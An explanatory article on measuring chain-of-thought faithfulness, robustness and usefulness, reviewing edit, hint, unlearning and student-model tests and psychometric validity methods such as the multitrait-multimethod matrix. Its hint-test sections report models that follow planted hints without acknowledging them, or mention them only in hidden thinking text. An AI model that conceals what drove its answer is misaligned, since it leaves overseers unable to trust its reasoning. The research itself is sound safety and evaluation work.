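# Are faithfulness, robustness and usefulness of model reasoning distinct properties?

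## What the three properties mean and how they are scored

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm typically writes that it needs the third side, uses the Pythagorean theorem to get 13 cm, and adds the three lengths to get 30 cm. Some models write these steps because they are prompted to think step by step, and others because their training rewarded doing so. Either way, writing the steps often makes the answers more accurate.

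The steps also look like an explanation of the answer, and many researchers treat them as one. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 papers on CoT by how heavily they relied on this view. They estimated that 21.7% of the papers based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the CoT is a true account of the model's computation. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did. If that assumption is false, a doctor who checks the reasoning behind a diagnosis, or a safety team that reads a model's reasoning for signs of deception, is not checking the computation that produced the answer.

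Researchers have tried to score the quality of a CoT, often under the name of faithfulness, robustness or usefulness. It is not obvious that these are three distinct properties.

### What the names mean

Faithfulness is how far the CoT reflects what produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. Their often-cited opinion piece, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, is about explanations of language software in general. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation is an approximation and loses information.

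Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four requirements. Changing a step should affect the conclusion (causal relevance). The conclusion should depend on the stated steps, not on some unstated motive (causal dependence). The CoT should disclose every critical cause (completeness), and its steps should meet the standards of correct reasoning (soundness). They call the four requirements jointly necessary, but also grant that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason badly.

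*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower, mathematical definition. The CoT ($X$) is faithful if the question ($Z$) influences the answer ($Y$) only through the CoT. This means that $p(y \mid z, x) = p(y \mid x)$, so once the CoT is known, the question gives no further information about the answer. By this definition, even a candid CoT is unfaithful if the model draws directly on the question while producing its answer.

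Robustness is how far the answer, or the reasoning, stays the same under changes that preserve meaning, so a complete definition must specify the change. Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024) scored one model on all three properties in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* To test robustness, they reword the CoT and check that the answer stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an older notion, in which small changes to the input should not change the explanation. A model might be robust in the first sense but not the second if it keeps its answer under any rewording of its CoT but writes quite different reasoning each time someone rewords the question.

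Usefulness, which some papers call utility, is how much the CoT helps someone or something other than the model that wrote it, such as a reader who wants to predict what the model will do or a smaller student model that learns the task from it. A CoT can lack usefulness without containing anything false. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports cases in which the CoT names no wrong cause, but a reader could not have predicted the model's action from it.

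All three properties differ from accuracy. A model with a false belief can report it faithfully and get the question wrong. It may give the same wrong answer however the question is reworded, and its CoT may help a reader predict the mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using answer keys in tests of faithfulness, since a good test has to work for incorrect predictions too. Faithfulness scores and accuracy gains can also diverge in practice. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service examination, writing a CoT raised accuracy by only one percentage point. Yet cutting the CoT short changed the model's answers more on LogiQA than on any other set except algebra problems.

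Plausibility, meaning how convincing the text sounds to a person, is another distinct property. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions, because the nicer-looking explanations go with the right answers, but they would learn nothing about how the system reached those answers. So an explanation can be useful, and look plausible when the answer is right, without being faithful. There is also some evidence that faithful reasoning can seem implausible. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, identified the steps that mattered to a model by erasing their content from the model, and found that people did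 not consider those steps plausible.

### One question, eight tests

Researchers cannot check a CoT against the model's true reasoning, because they have no direct access to that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues call this a key limitation of their own tests. In psychological measurement, a property that must be inferred because it cannot be observed directly, such as intelligence or anxiety, is called a construct. Faithfulness is a construct, and so are robustness and usefulness as general properties of a CoT. A metric is a specific procedure that turns a model's behaviour into a score. It can give precise, repeatable scores and still be a poor measure of the construct it is named after. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) therefore separates the question of whether evaluators have defined a property clearly from whether their task captures it.

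An invented question will serve to illustrate the common metrics:

> Which of these is heaviest? (A) a cat, (B) an elephant, (C) a horse, (D) a goat.

Suppose that a model answers B after writing this CoT:

> An adult elephant weighs several tonnes. A horse weighs about half a tonne. Cats and goats weigh far less. So the elephant is the heaviest.

| Test | What changes | What researchers record | Good result | Usual label |
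|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a mistake | One sentence of the CoT: "An adult elephant weighs forty kilograms" | Whether the answer is still B | A different answer | Faithfulness |
| Paraphrasing | The wording of the CoT: "Fully grown elephants come to several tonnes" | Whether the answer is still B, or whether accuracy holds | No change | Robustness or faithfulness |
| Early answering | The length of the CoT, which now stops after a sentence or two | Whether the answer is already B | Not B until late in the CoT | Faithfulness |
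| Filler | The whole CoT, which becomes "…" | Whether the answer is still B | A different answer | Faithfulness |
| Counterfactual | The question: option B becomes "a toy elephant" | If the answer moves to C, whether the new CoT mentions the toy | A mention | Faithfulness |
| Planted hint | The prompt, which gains "A professor thinks the answer is C" | If the answer moves to C, whether the CoT mentions the professor | A mention | Faithfulness |
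| Unlearning | The model itself, after training that makes the elephant sentence less likely | Whether the model still answers B without writing a CoT | A different answer | Faithfulness |
| Student model | What a second model sees: the question with or without the CoT | How much better it predicts the answer with the CoT | A large gain | Usefulness |

### Edits to the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues proposed the four tests that edit the CoT. In the test that adds a mistake, they had a separate model write a false version of one sentence, let the tested model continue the CoT from there, and then asked for the answer. The tested model can catch the error as it continues. A model that openly corrects the elephant's weight and returns to B gets the same score as a model that ignored its CoT.

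For early answering, they gave the model none of the CoT, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and recorded how often its answer matched the one it gave with the full CoT. The score is the area above the curve that plots the match rate against the share of the CoT provided. It is close to 0 when the model would have given the same answer from the start. The algebra problems scored 0.44, and an easy set of school science questions scored 0.02. The elephant question would presumably also score close to 0, because a capable model needs no written reasoning to pick B. But a CoT the model didn't need can still correctly describe why it picked B. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may be faithful even when it comes after the conclusion is already fixed.

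The original study used paraphrasing and filler for a different purpose, to find out why a CoT improves accuracy at all. The exact wording might carry information that people cannot read, or the extra tokens, the units of text that a model processes, might let the model do more computation. Lanham and colleagues therefore measured accuracy. Paraphrasing barely changed it for almost all the question sets, and filler did not raise it, which was evidence against both explanations. Other researchers use the filler edit with a different measurement. Wang and colleagues, for instance, count how often the answer changes when filler replaces the CoT, whether or not the original answer was right.

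The resulting score is a rate of changed answers. For $M$ questions, let $\hat{y}_i$ be the model's answer to question $i$ with its own CoT, and let $\hat{y}'_i$ be its answer after the edit. Then

$$\text{rate of changed answers} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}'_i \neq \hat{y}_i\right],$$

where the term in the sum equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. An edit that changes 30 answers out of 100 gives a rate of 0.30. Researchers who add mistakes or insert filler hope for a high rate, and those who paraphrase hope for a low one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, use a finer version. They measure how far the edit lowers the probability that the model gives to its original answer, so that a near miss also counts for something.

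### Edits to the question

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced the counterfactual test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They applied it to short explanations, and researchers later adopted it for CoT. They searched for words that changed a model's prediction when inserted into the input, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned those words. In one case the model had to judge whether a description of a man in a black suit fitted the sentence "A tall person in a suit". Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the verdict from neutral to contradiction, but the explanation mentioned only the man's height. On one dataset, the search found such an unmentioned insertion for up to 59% of the questions. Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading such a figure as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. The test covers only the insertions that the search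 finds, and an inserted word may act indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the input.

Wang and colleagues also change the question, but they keep the old CoT and want the answer to stay the same. If the options now include a toy elephant while the CoT still describes a real one, a model that answers from its CoT should choose B. In the counterfactual test, the model writes a new CoT for the new question, so C is the sensible answer and the CoT has to account for it.

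A planted hint works much like an inserted word, except that the researcher knows in advance which answer it points to. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) first record the model's answer without a hint, then add a hint pointing to a randomly chosen different option. They score only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option, using a second model to judge whether the CoT mentions the hint. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

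Researchers disagree about whether a CoT is unfaithful if it omits a hint the model used. Zaman and Srivastava argue that such a CoT can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because everything it does include may be correct. Barez and colleagues treat completeness as part of faithfulness. Some of the disagreement is therefore about the definition of faithfulness, which no experiment will settle. The score also depends on whether the judge reads the model's thinking text or only its answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which reasoning models had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the thinking text but not in the answer text that a user sees. Hints can also be correct, and for that case *Unspoken Hints* (2025) records accuracy and acknowledgement separately, so a model that copies a correct hint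 without mentioning it does well on accuracy and badly on acknowledgement.

### Edits to the model's knowledge

After the line about the elephant's weight is deleted from the CoT, the model still has that fact stored in its weights, the numbers that training sets, and can use it to answer B. Tutek and colleagues raise this objection to every test that edits only text. They say such tests measure contextual faithfulness, the relation between the answer and the text in front of the model. Measuring parametric faithfulness, the relation between the CoT and what the model's weights store, requires changing the weights.

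Tutek and colleagues split the CoT into sentences and test them one at a time. They train the model further to make one sentence less probable, then have the altered model answer the question directly, with no CoT. If the answer changes after this training on any one sentence, the CoT counts as faithful. Because retraining could also change answers by damaging the model, they check that the target sentence has become less probable, that answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset mostly stay the same, and that scores on a broad knowledge test remain similar.

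An unchanged answer may mean that the CoT was unfaithful, but it may also mean that the training failed to remove the knowledge it targeted, or that the model could reach the answer another way. For example, it could identify elephants as the largest land animals without using their weight in tonnes. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their score as a lower bound.

### Help for a student model

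Researchers usually score usefulness by testing whether an observer can predict the model's answer better with the explanation than without it. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a small language model as the observer and checked that choice against two experiments with people. A raw gain in prediction is a flawed score because the explanation can give away the answer. The elephant CoT ends by naming the elephant, so the observer could copy the last sentence and learn nothing from the rest.

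Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) deals with this by sorting cases into two groups, according to whether the student can name the answer from the explanation alone. Within each group, the researchers compute the average gain from seeing the explanation with the question rather than the question alone. LAS is the plain average of the two gains. As an invented example, suppose the gain is 2 percentage points over 900 cases that give the answer away and 10 points over 100 cases that do not. LAS is then 6 points, whereas an average over all 1,000 cases would be 2.8. The equal weighting matters because giveaways are so common. Hase and colleagues estimated that explanations written by people gave the answer away about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. However, equal weighting also means that a small group of cases can have half the weight in the score.

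The student is graded on whether it gives the model's own answer, right or wrong. If the model's answer had been that the horse was heaviest, a CoT that led the student to the same answer would have scored well. A researcher who wanted CoTs that teach the task would grade the student against the correct answer instead, and might well rank the same CoTs differently.

### Three competing answers

Suppose that a developer retrains a model and its scores for faithfulness, robustness and usefulness all go up. How much has improved?

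Scores for faithfulness, robustness and usefulness may measure three different things, if the names are accurate and the properties are separable. In that case, good measures of faithfulness should agree with one another more closely than they agree with measures of robustness or usefulness. A developer would keep tracking all three, since the next round of training could raise one and lower another. An auditor would ask for the score that fits the job, which is faithfulness when people read the CoT to catch hidden motives, and mainly usefulness when the CoT is meant to train other models.

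Alternatively, all three scores may share an artifact, such as accuracy or a general readiness to change answers after any edit. Lanham and colleagues found that on most of their tasks, writing a CoT changed the largest model's answer less often than a smaller model's, which is one way ability could affect a score labelled faithfulness. If something like this explains the whole rise, the developer has made one improvement and counted it three times. The remedy would be to compare models of equal accuracy and drop the expensive tests if no differences remain. An auditor would then treat three good scores as a single piece of evidence. An artifact could also explain only part of the rise in each score.

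The last possibility is that there are more than three properties. Sensitivity to a false step, disclosure of a hint and dependence on a stored fact may be separate properties that are all called faithfulness. Sun and colleagues describe the tests that edit text as "a family of related but distinct properties". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that draws on the same experiments, recommends evaluating the metrics as a family. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) likewise treats text edits and unlearning as probes of different dimensions. A developer who accepted this view would report the result of each specific test, including the kind of hint or edit used, instead of a faithfulness score. An auditor worried about undisclosed influences would ask for hint tests and disregard a high score on a filler-text test.

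## How to test whether measures capture different properties

The three competing answers differ on which scores should rise and fall together. Psychologists study correlations to try to settle similar disputes, such as whether social intelligence differs from general intelligence. A correlation, written $r$, is 1 when two scores rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises.

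If a faithfulness score and a usefulness score correlate at 0.60 across a set of models, both may measure the same property, or the same flaw in the procedure may affect both. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to tell these explanations apart. A researcher measures several properties, called traits, with several methods each, and puts all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) matrix.

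One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates rated each child's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test covered the same four traits. The classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but their ratings of a trait correlated with the test scores for that same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. Together, these correlations suggest that the classmates mostly gave a child high or low marks for everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. The ratings alone are therefore weak evidence that courteous children are also honest and hard-working. Differences in scores that come from how something is measured, such as this halo effect, are called method variance.

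### The cells of the matrix

Suppose a researcher scores 100 models on faithfulness, robustness and usefulness, using two methods. The first method counts answer changes. It measures faithfulness with the added-mistake test, robustness with the paraphrasing test, and usefulness by how often a student model switches to the model's answer after reading the CoT. A higher score is always better. In the second method, a separate language model acts as a judge, reading the CoTs and rating each property from 1 to 10. Each model then has six scores, which gives 15 correlations between pairs of scores.

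| Kind of cell | Property | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (monotrait-monomethod) | Same | Same | Two runs of the added-mistake test |
| Validity value (monotrait-heteromethod) | Same | Different | Added-mistake test and judge's faithfulness rating |
| Heterotrait-monomethod | Different | Same | Judge's faithfulness and robustness ratings |
| Heterotrait-heteromethod | Different | Different | Added-mistake test and judge's robustness rating |

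Campbell and Fiske set out four criteria:

1. The validity values should be significantly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each validity value should be higher than the correlations that either of its two scores has with a different property measured by a different method.
3. Each validity value should also be higher than the correlations between different properties measured by the same method.
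4. The properties should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses. If robustness and usefulness are the closest pair in the answer-change scores, they should be the closest pair in the judge's ratings too.

The requirement that validity values exceed zero tests convergent validity, which means that measures of the same construct agree even when their methods differ. The other three criteria test discriminant validity, which means that measures of different constructs agree less. Campbell and Fiske remark that published data often failed the comparison in criterion 2, though it may seem too obvious to need stating.

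Here is an invented matrix that passes. F, R and U stand for faithfulness, robustness and usefulness. The validity values are in bold, and the reliabilities are in brackets.

| | Changes: F | Changes: R | Changes: U | Judge: F | Judge: R | Judge: U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes: F | (0.85) | | | | | |
| Changes: R | 0.30 | (0.88) | | | | |
| Changes: U | 0.25 | 0.35 | (0.80) | | | |
| Judge: F | **0.60** | 0.20 | 0.15 | (0.90) | | |
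| Judge: R | 0.15 | **0.65** | 0.25 | 0.35 | (0.86) | |
| Judge: U | 0.10 | 0.25 | **0.55** | 0.30 | 0.40 | (0.88) |

The lowest validity value, 0.55, is higher than the largest correlation between different properties, 0.40. Robustness and usefulness are the most strongly correlated pair throughout. Some method variance remains, since faithfulness and robustness correlate at 0.30 or 0.35 when one method measures both, but at 0.15 or 0.20 when the methods differ.

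The next matrix fails.

| | Changes: F | Changes: R | Changes: U | Judge: F | Judge: R | Judge: U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes: F | (0.85) | | | | | |
| Changes: R | 0.65 | (0.88) | | | | |
| Changes: U | 0.60 | 0.70 | (0.80) | | | |
| Judge: F | **0.30** | 0.30 | 0.25 | (0.90) | | |
| Judge: R | 0.35 | **0.35** | 0.30 | 0.75 | (0.86) | |
| Judge: U | 0.25 | 0.35 | **0.30** | 0.70 | 0.80 | (0.88) |

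The scores now group by method. The judge's ratings could correlate because of a halo effect, with fluent CoTs getting high marks for everything. The answer-change scores could correlate because some models end their CoTs with an explicit conclusion and then copy it. This habit alone would let a model do well on all three tests, since it would change its answer when an added mistake leads to a different conclusion, keep its answer when a paraphrase leaves the conclusion unchanged, and give the student model a conclusion that is easy to copy.

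The validity values in this matrix are still significantly above zero, because a correlation of 0.30 across 100 models is unlikely to be chance. A researcher who published only the two faithfulness scores could present that 0.30 as evidence that the added-mistake test works. But the test correlates slightly more with the judge's robustness rating, at 0.35. Campbell and Fiske warn that validity values taken out of the full matrix are deceptive for this reason. The pattern among properties is also not enough by itself, since even in this matrix robustness and usefulness are the most correlated pair within each method, and faithfulness and usefulness the least.

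### A single number for each pair

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) condenses the comparison for a pair of properties. It divides the average correlation between measures of different properties by the typical correlation between measures of the same property:

$$\text{HTMT}_{FR} = \frac{\text{mean correlation between an F score and an R score}}{\sqrt{\bar{r}_{FF}\,\bar{r}_{RR}}},$$

where $\bar{r}_{FF}$ is the average correlation among the faithfulness scores and $\bar{r}_{RR}$ the average among the robustness scores. With two methods, each of these averages is just one validity value, and the numerator averages four correlations. For the passing matrix,

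$$\text{HTMT}_{FR} = \frac{(0.30 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.20)/4}{\sqrt{0.60 \times 0.65}} = \frac{0.25}{0.62} = 0.40.$$

| Pair | Passing matrix | Failing matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness and robustness | 0.40 | 1.58 |
| Faithfulness and usefulness | 0.35 | 1.50 |
| Robustness and usefulness | 0.52 | 1.66 |

A common rule of thumb treats a ratio above 0.85 or 0.90 as a sign that two properties are not distinct. The numerator includes pairs that share a method, so method variance raises the ratio. When only pairs with different methods are counted, the ratio for faithfulness and robustness falls to 0.28 in the passing matrix and 1.00 in the failing one. In the failing matrix, then, scores from different methods agree no better on average when both are named for the same property than when one is named faithfulness and the other robustness.

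The ratio also assumes that all measures of a property reflect it equally strongly. *HTMT2* (Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler, 2021) describes this as unlikely in most studies and offers a version that relaxes the assumption. If some models change their answers after any edit, they will do well on the added-mistake test and badly on the paraphrasing test, which produces a negative correlation between the two scores. A strong negative correlation also means the measures fail to separate the properties, so researchers should compare the absolute values of the correlations.

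### Choosing the methods

The matrix can separate property from method only if the methods really differ. On Campbell and Fiske's scale, reliability is agreement between measurements of a property by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between methods as different as possible. Early answering and filler both remove text from the CoT and then compare answers, so agreement between them is closer to reliability. Agreement between an added-mistake test and a test that alters the model's weights would be better evidence of validity.

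Language-model judges are a doubtful second method, because they may share biases with the models whose text they rate. For this reason, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings of a 300-response sample as its main standard and a model judge's ratings of all 2,500 responses as a secondary one.

When two methods of measuring the same property disagree, Campbell and Fiske suggest that both methods may be inadequate, one may measure something else, or the property may not be a single thing. If measures of faithfulness disagree, only the last explanation would support the view that "faithfulness" covers several properties.

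What counts as a method also depends on the researcher's aim. Campbell and Fiske showed this with data from a 1936 study that used memory, comprehension and vocabulary tasks to measure social intelligence and mental alertness. The tasks failed to separate the two traits. When Campbell and Fiske instead treated these three abilities as the traits, and social or abstract content as the method, comprehension and vocabulary showed some validity. Similarly, a model's tendency to change its answers would be a nuisance to someone measuring faithfulness, but the main result for someone studying how easily edits change those answers.

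### Splitting a score into property, method and error

The same reasoning can take the form of an equation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the latent factor model as the simplest mathematical way to express convergent and discriminant validity. A factor is an unobserved variable that helps to explain why scores correlate. With factors for both property and method, the model is

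$$\text{score}_{pm} = \lambda_{pm} \times \text{property}_p + \gamma_{pm} \times \text{method}_m + \text{error}_{pm}.$$

The subscript $p$ marks the property and $m$ the method. The loadings $\lambda_{pm}$ and $\gamma_{pm}$ give how strongly each factor influences the score. If all scores and factors have a variance of 1, and the property, method and error parts are independent, then a factor's squared loading is its share of the variance in the score.

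Suppose that every score has a loading of 0.8 on its property and 0.4 on its method. Property then accounts for 64% of the variance, method for 16% and error for the remaining 20%. Suppose also that any two properties correlate at 0.3 and that the methods are independent of each other. The model implies these correlations:

- same property, different methods: $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$
- different properties, same method: $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.35$
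- different properties, different methods: $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.19$

These values are close to those in the passing matrix. Swapping the two loadings gives 0.16, 0.69 and 0.05, which reproduces the failing matrix's strong grouping by method. It doesn't reproduce the correlations of about 0.3 between scores that share neither property nor method. Those might arise because the two methods are related, or because something else, such as accuracy, raises all six scores.

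Campbell and Fiske found this ambiguity in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. By one estimate, a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variance, the form of the question for just over 21%, and the subject matter for just over 11%. The general factor might have reflected real competence, perhaps from workshop experience. It might also have come from the multiple-choice format that both forms shared, or from differences in how hard people tried. Campbell and Fiske concluded that interpreting it would require more varied methods and more independent traits.

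In exploratory factor analysis, every score can load on every factor, and the researcher uses the resulting loadings to decide what the factors might be. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher fixes some loadings at zero in advance. For instance, the judge's faithfulness rating might load only on faithfulness and on the judge. The researcher then checks how closely the model's implied correlations match the observed ones. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, point out that these techniques can indicate how many constructs the scores capture, but not what the constructs are. A good fit for a three-factor model is also weak evidence of three distinct properties if the factors correlate at, say, 0.95.

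Models with both property and method factors are hard to estimate, partly because they have so many unknowns. The six invented scores supply 21 numbers (six variances and 15 covariances), which are too few to determine the full model's 22 unknowns: six property loadings, six method loadings, six error variances, three correlations between properties and one between methods. A third method would give 45 numbers for 33 unknowns, but estimation can still fail. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, report that such models often fail to reach a solution, or reach an impossible one with negative error variances. This happens even with data simulated to fit the model.

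Researchers can simplify the model by assuming that methods are uncorrelated or by dropping one method factor, but each simplification restricts the method effects the model can represent. Marsh and colleagues prefer to apply the 1959 criteria to correlations with measurement error removed. They estimate these correlations by measuring each combination of property and method with several indicators, then test the criteria statistically. In a CoT study, using several indicators would mean running each test on several separate sets of questions.

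### Correcting for noise

Measurement error lowers correlations. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that is not random error, and researchers can estimate it by running the same test twice and correlating the results. If $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation between two scores, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are their reliabilities, the estimated correlation without random error is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}.$$

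If two faithfulness tests correlate at 0.25 and both have a reliability of 0.5, the correlation corrected for unreliability is $0.25/\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.50$. Tests this noisy would be expected to correlate at only 0.50 even if they measured the same property. A low correlation between two faithfulness tests is therefore weak evidence about whether faithfulness is one property, unless the researcher also reports the tests' reliabilities.

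Unequal reliabilities can distort the whole matrix. A true correlation of 0.70 would appear as 0.47 if one score had a reliability of 0.5 and the other 0.9. If the answer-change tests are noisy and the judge is consistent, the validity values shrink while the correlations among the judge's ratings stay high, so method variance looks larger than it is.

The correction can also overestimate the correlation. Xiao and colleagues note that coefficient alpha, a common estimate of reliability, is a lower bound. If the estimate is too low, the corrected correlation will be too high, sometimes above 1. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are uncorrelated. If a researcher samples one CoT per question and uses it for both tests, an unusually poor CoT affects both scores. This shared noise raises the observed correlation, and the correction magnifies the increase. The correction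 doesn't remove method variance either, because that variance is consistent from run to run and so counts as reliable.

### Adjusting for accuracy

A partial correlation estimates how strongly two scores would correlate among models with the same value of a third variable. For scores $x$ and $y$ and a third variable $z$,

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

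Suppose faithfulness and usefulness correlate at 0.60, and each correlates at 0.70 with accuracy. Their partial correlation, controlling for accuracy, is $(0.60 - 0.49)/(1 - 0.49) = 0.22$, so accuracy accounts for much of the agreement but apparently not all.

The remaining 0.22 could itself come from noise in the accuracy score. If that score has a reliability of 0.8 and the other two scores have no error, correcting for unreliability raises both correlations with accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78. The partial correlation then drops to about −0.03. Adjusting for a noisy measure of accuracy removes only part of accuracy's effect, and the rest can easily be mistaken for a separate property.

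Adjusting for accuracy can also remove too much. If relying on its written steps helps a model get answers right, faithfulness causes some of the variation in accuracy, and holding accuracy constant discards part of what the researcher wanted to measure. The formula is the same whether accuracy causes the other scores or results from them.

### Comparing models or comparing questions

The correlations can describe differences between models or differences between questions put to the same model, and the two can have opposite signs. In this invented example, each score is out of 100:

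| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Faithfulness 10, usefulness 30 | Faithfulness 30, usefulness 10 | 20 for both |
| Model B | Faithfulness 50, usefulness 70 | Faithfulness 70, usefulness 50 | 60 for both |

Model B has the higher average on both faithfulness and usefulness, so comparing the models suggests that the two properties are positively correlated. Within each model, however, the more faithful CoTs are less useful. This could happen if hard questions make a model depend on its written steps, but those steps are too difficult for the student model to follow. Pooling the four pairs of scores gives a correlation of 0.60, which hides the negative relation within each model.

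People need the comparison across models to choose a model, and the comparison across questions to decide which individual CoTs to trust. Published matrices differ in the units they compare. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave two personality questionnaires to 18 models and built a separate matrix for each model from 1,250 variations of the prompt. For GPT-4o, the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait correlated at 0.90 on average. So a prompt that raised extraversion, for example, on one questionnaire tended to raise it on the other, but this does not show that the questionnaires would rank different models in the same order.

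Comparisons across models also tend to have small samples. With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.75, which is too wide for most of the comparisons in a matrix. Models from the same family are not independent observations. For this reason, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 53 models from 31 families, resampled whole families to estimate uncertainty. A study limited to models with similar scores will also find weaker correlations than one with a wide range of scores, as Campbell and Fiske warned about samples of people.

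### How much does method matter?

Psychologists disagree about how large method variance usually is. Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues (2003), in *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research*, treat it as a serious and widespread problem. They cite an analysis of 70 MTMM studies in which method accounted for about 26% of the variance in a typical measure. If a single method factor accounted for that much of the variance in each of two scores, and affected both in the same direction, the scores would correlate at 0.26 even if the properties were unrelated.

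Spector (2006), in *Method Variance in Organizational Research*, replied that the problem is exaggerated. If using the same method automatically raised correlations, every pair of measures in a questionnaire should correlate at least somewhat, yet many pairs have correlations near zero. He recommended looking for biases that affect particular combinations of construct and method, instead of assuming one effect for each method.

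For CoT tests, Spector's advice seems more practical. A model that readily changes its answers would score higher on added-mistake tests and lower on paraphrasing tests, so a single correction for "the answer-change method" would make little sense. But his argument doesn't show that method effects are small in any given set of tests, so researchers still have to measure them.

Even a strong general factor need not reflect a common cause. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a general ability. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) offered another explanation, called mutualism, in which growth in one mental ability promotes growth in others. For example, a better memory might help a child learn words, and a larger vocabulary might make things easier to remember.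 In their simulations, the abilities become positively correlated across people, and factor analysis produces a general factor even though the simulation contains no general ability.

Something similar could happen as a model trains. Clearer steps might be more worth relying on, and a model that relies on its steps might gain more from making them clear. Usefulness and faithfulness would then rise together without being the same property or sharing an artifact. Correlations cannot rule this out, but an experiment that changes one property directly and measures the other has a better chance of doing so.

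### The matrix in language-model research

Xiao and colleagues applied these methods to evaluating generated text in 2023. They analysed 1,700 news summaries written by 17 models. Three experts had rated each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Different experts' coherence ratings correlated at 0.69 to 0.81, and the same expert's ratings of coherence and relevance correlated nearly as highly, at 0.65 to 0.71. A four-factor model fitted the ratings well, but coherence and relevance were so highly correlated that Xiao and colleagues doubted whether the experts had rated them separately.

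The language-model judge did worse. Its coherence score, which used GPT-4, correlated at 0.65 with the experts' ratings of coherence but at 0.75 with their ratings of both fluency and relevance. With only 17 models, that gap could be chance, and language-model judges have changed a great deal since. Still, the judge's scores for different qualities often correlated above 0.70 with one another, so they grouped by method, as in the failing matrix.

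Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) later applied this approach to explanations in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*. The explanations they studied describe patterns inside a model, such as a group of internal activations that responds to words about computer networks. They first checked the reliability of their faithfulness and readability measures and discarded four. They then tested whether the remaining measures of each property agreed with each other and distinguished that property from the other. This is a close precedent for a study of CoT, although their faithfulness measures alter the model's internal activations rather than its written reasoning.

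Such checks are still uncommon. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Of these articles, 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, 35.2% compared it with benchmarks of similar phenomena, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

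*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general MTMM framework for language models. It represents a model's outputs as points in a space and defines nine metrics as distances or spreads within that space. One metric compares how much a model's outputs vary across paraphrased prompts with and without a CoT. The matrix lists the names of metrics where Campbell and Fiske's has correlations, and Sakhawat and colleagues compute no correlations. They describe instability, position and coverage as independent dimensions, but testing this assumption would require those correlations. They also exclude formal logic, arithmetic and code, which rules out many of the tasks for which models write a CoT.

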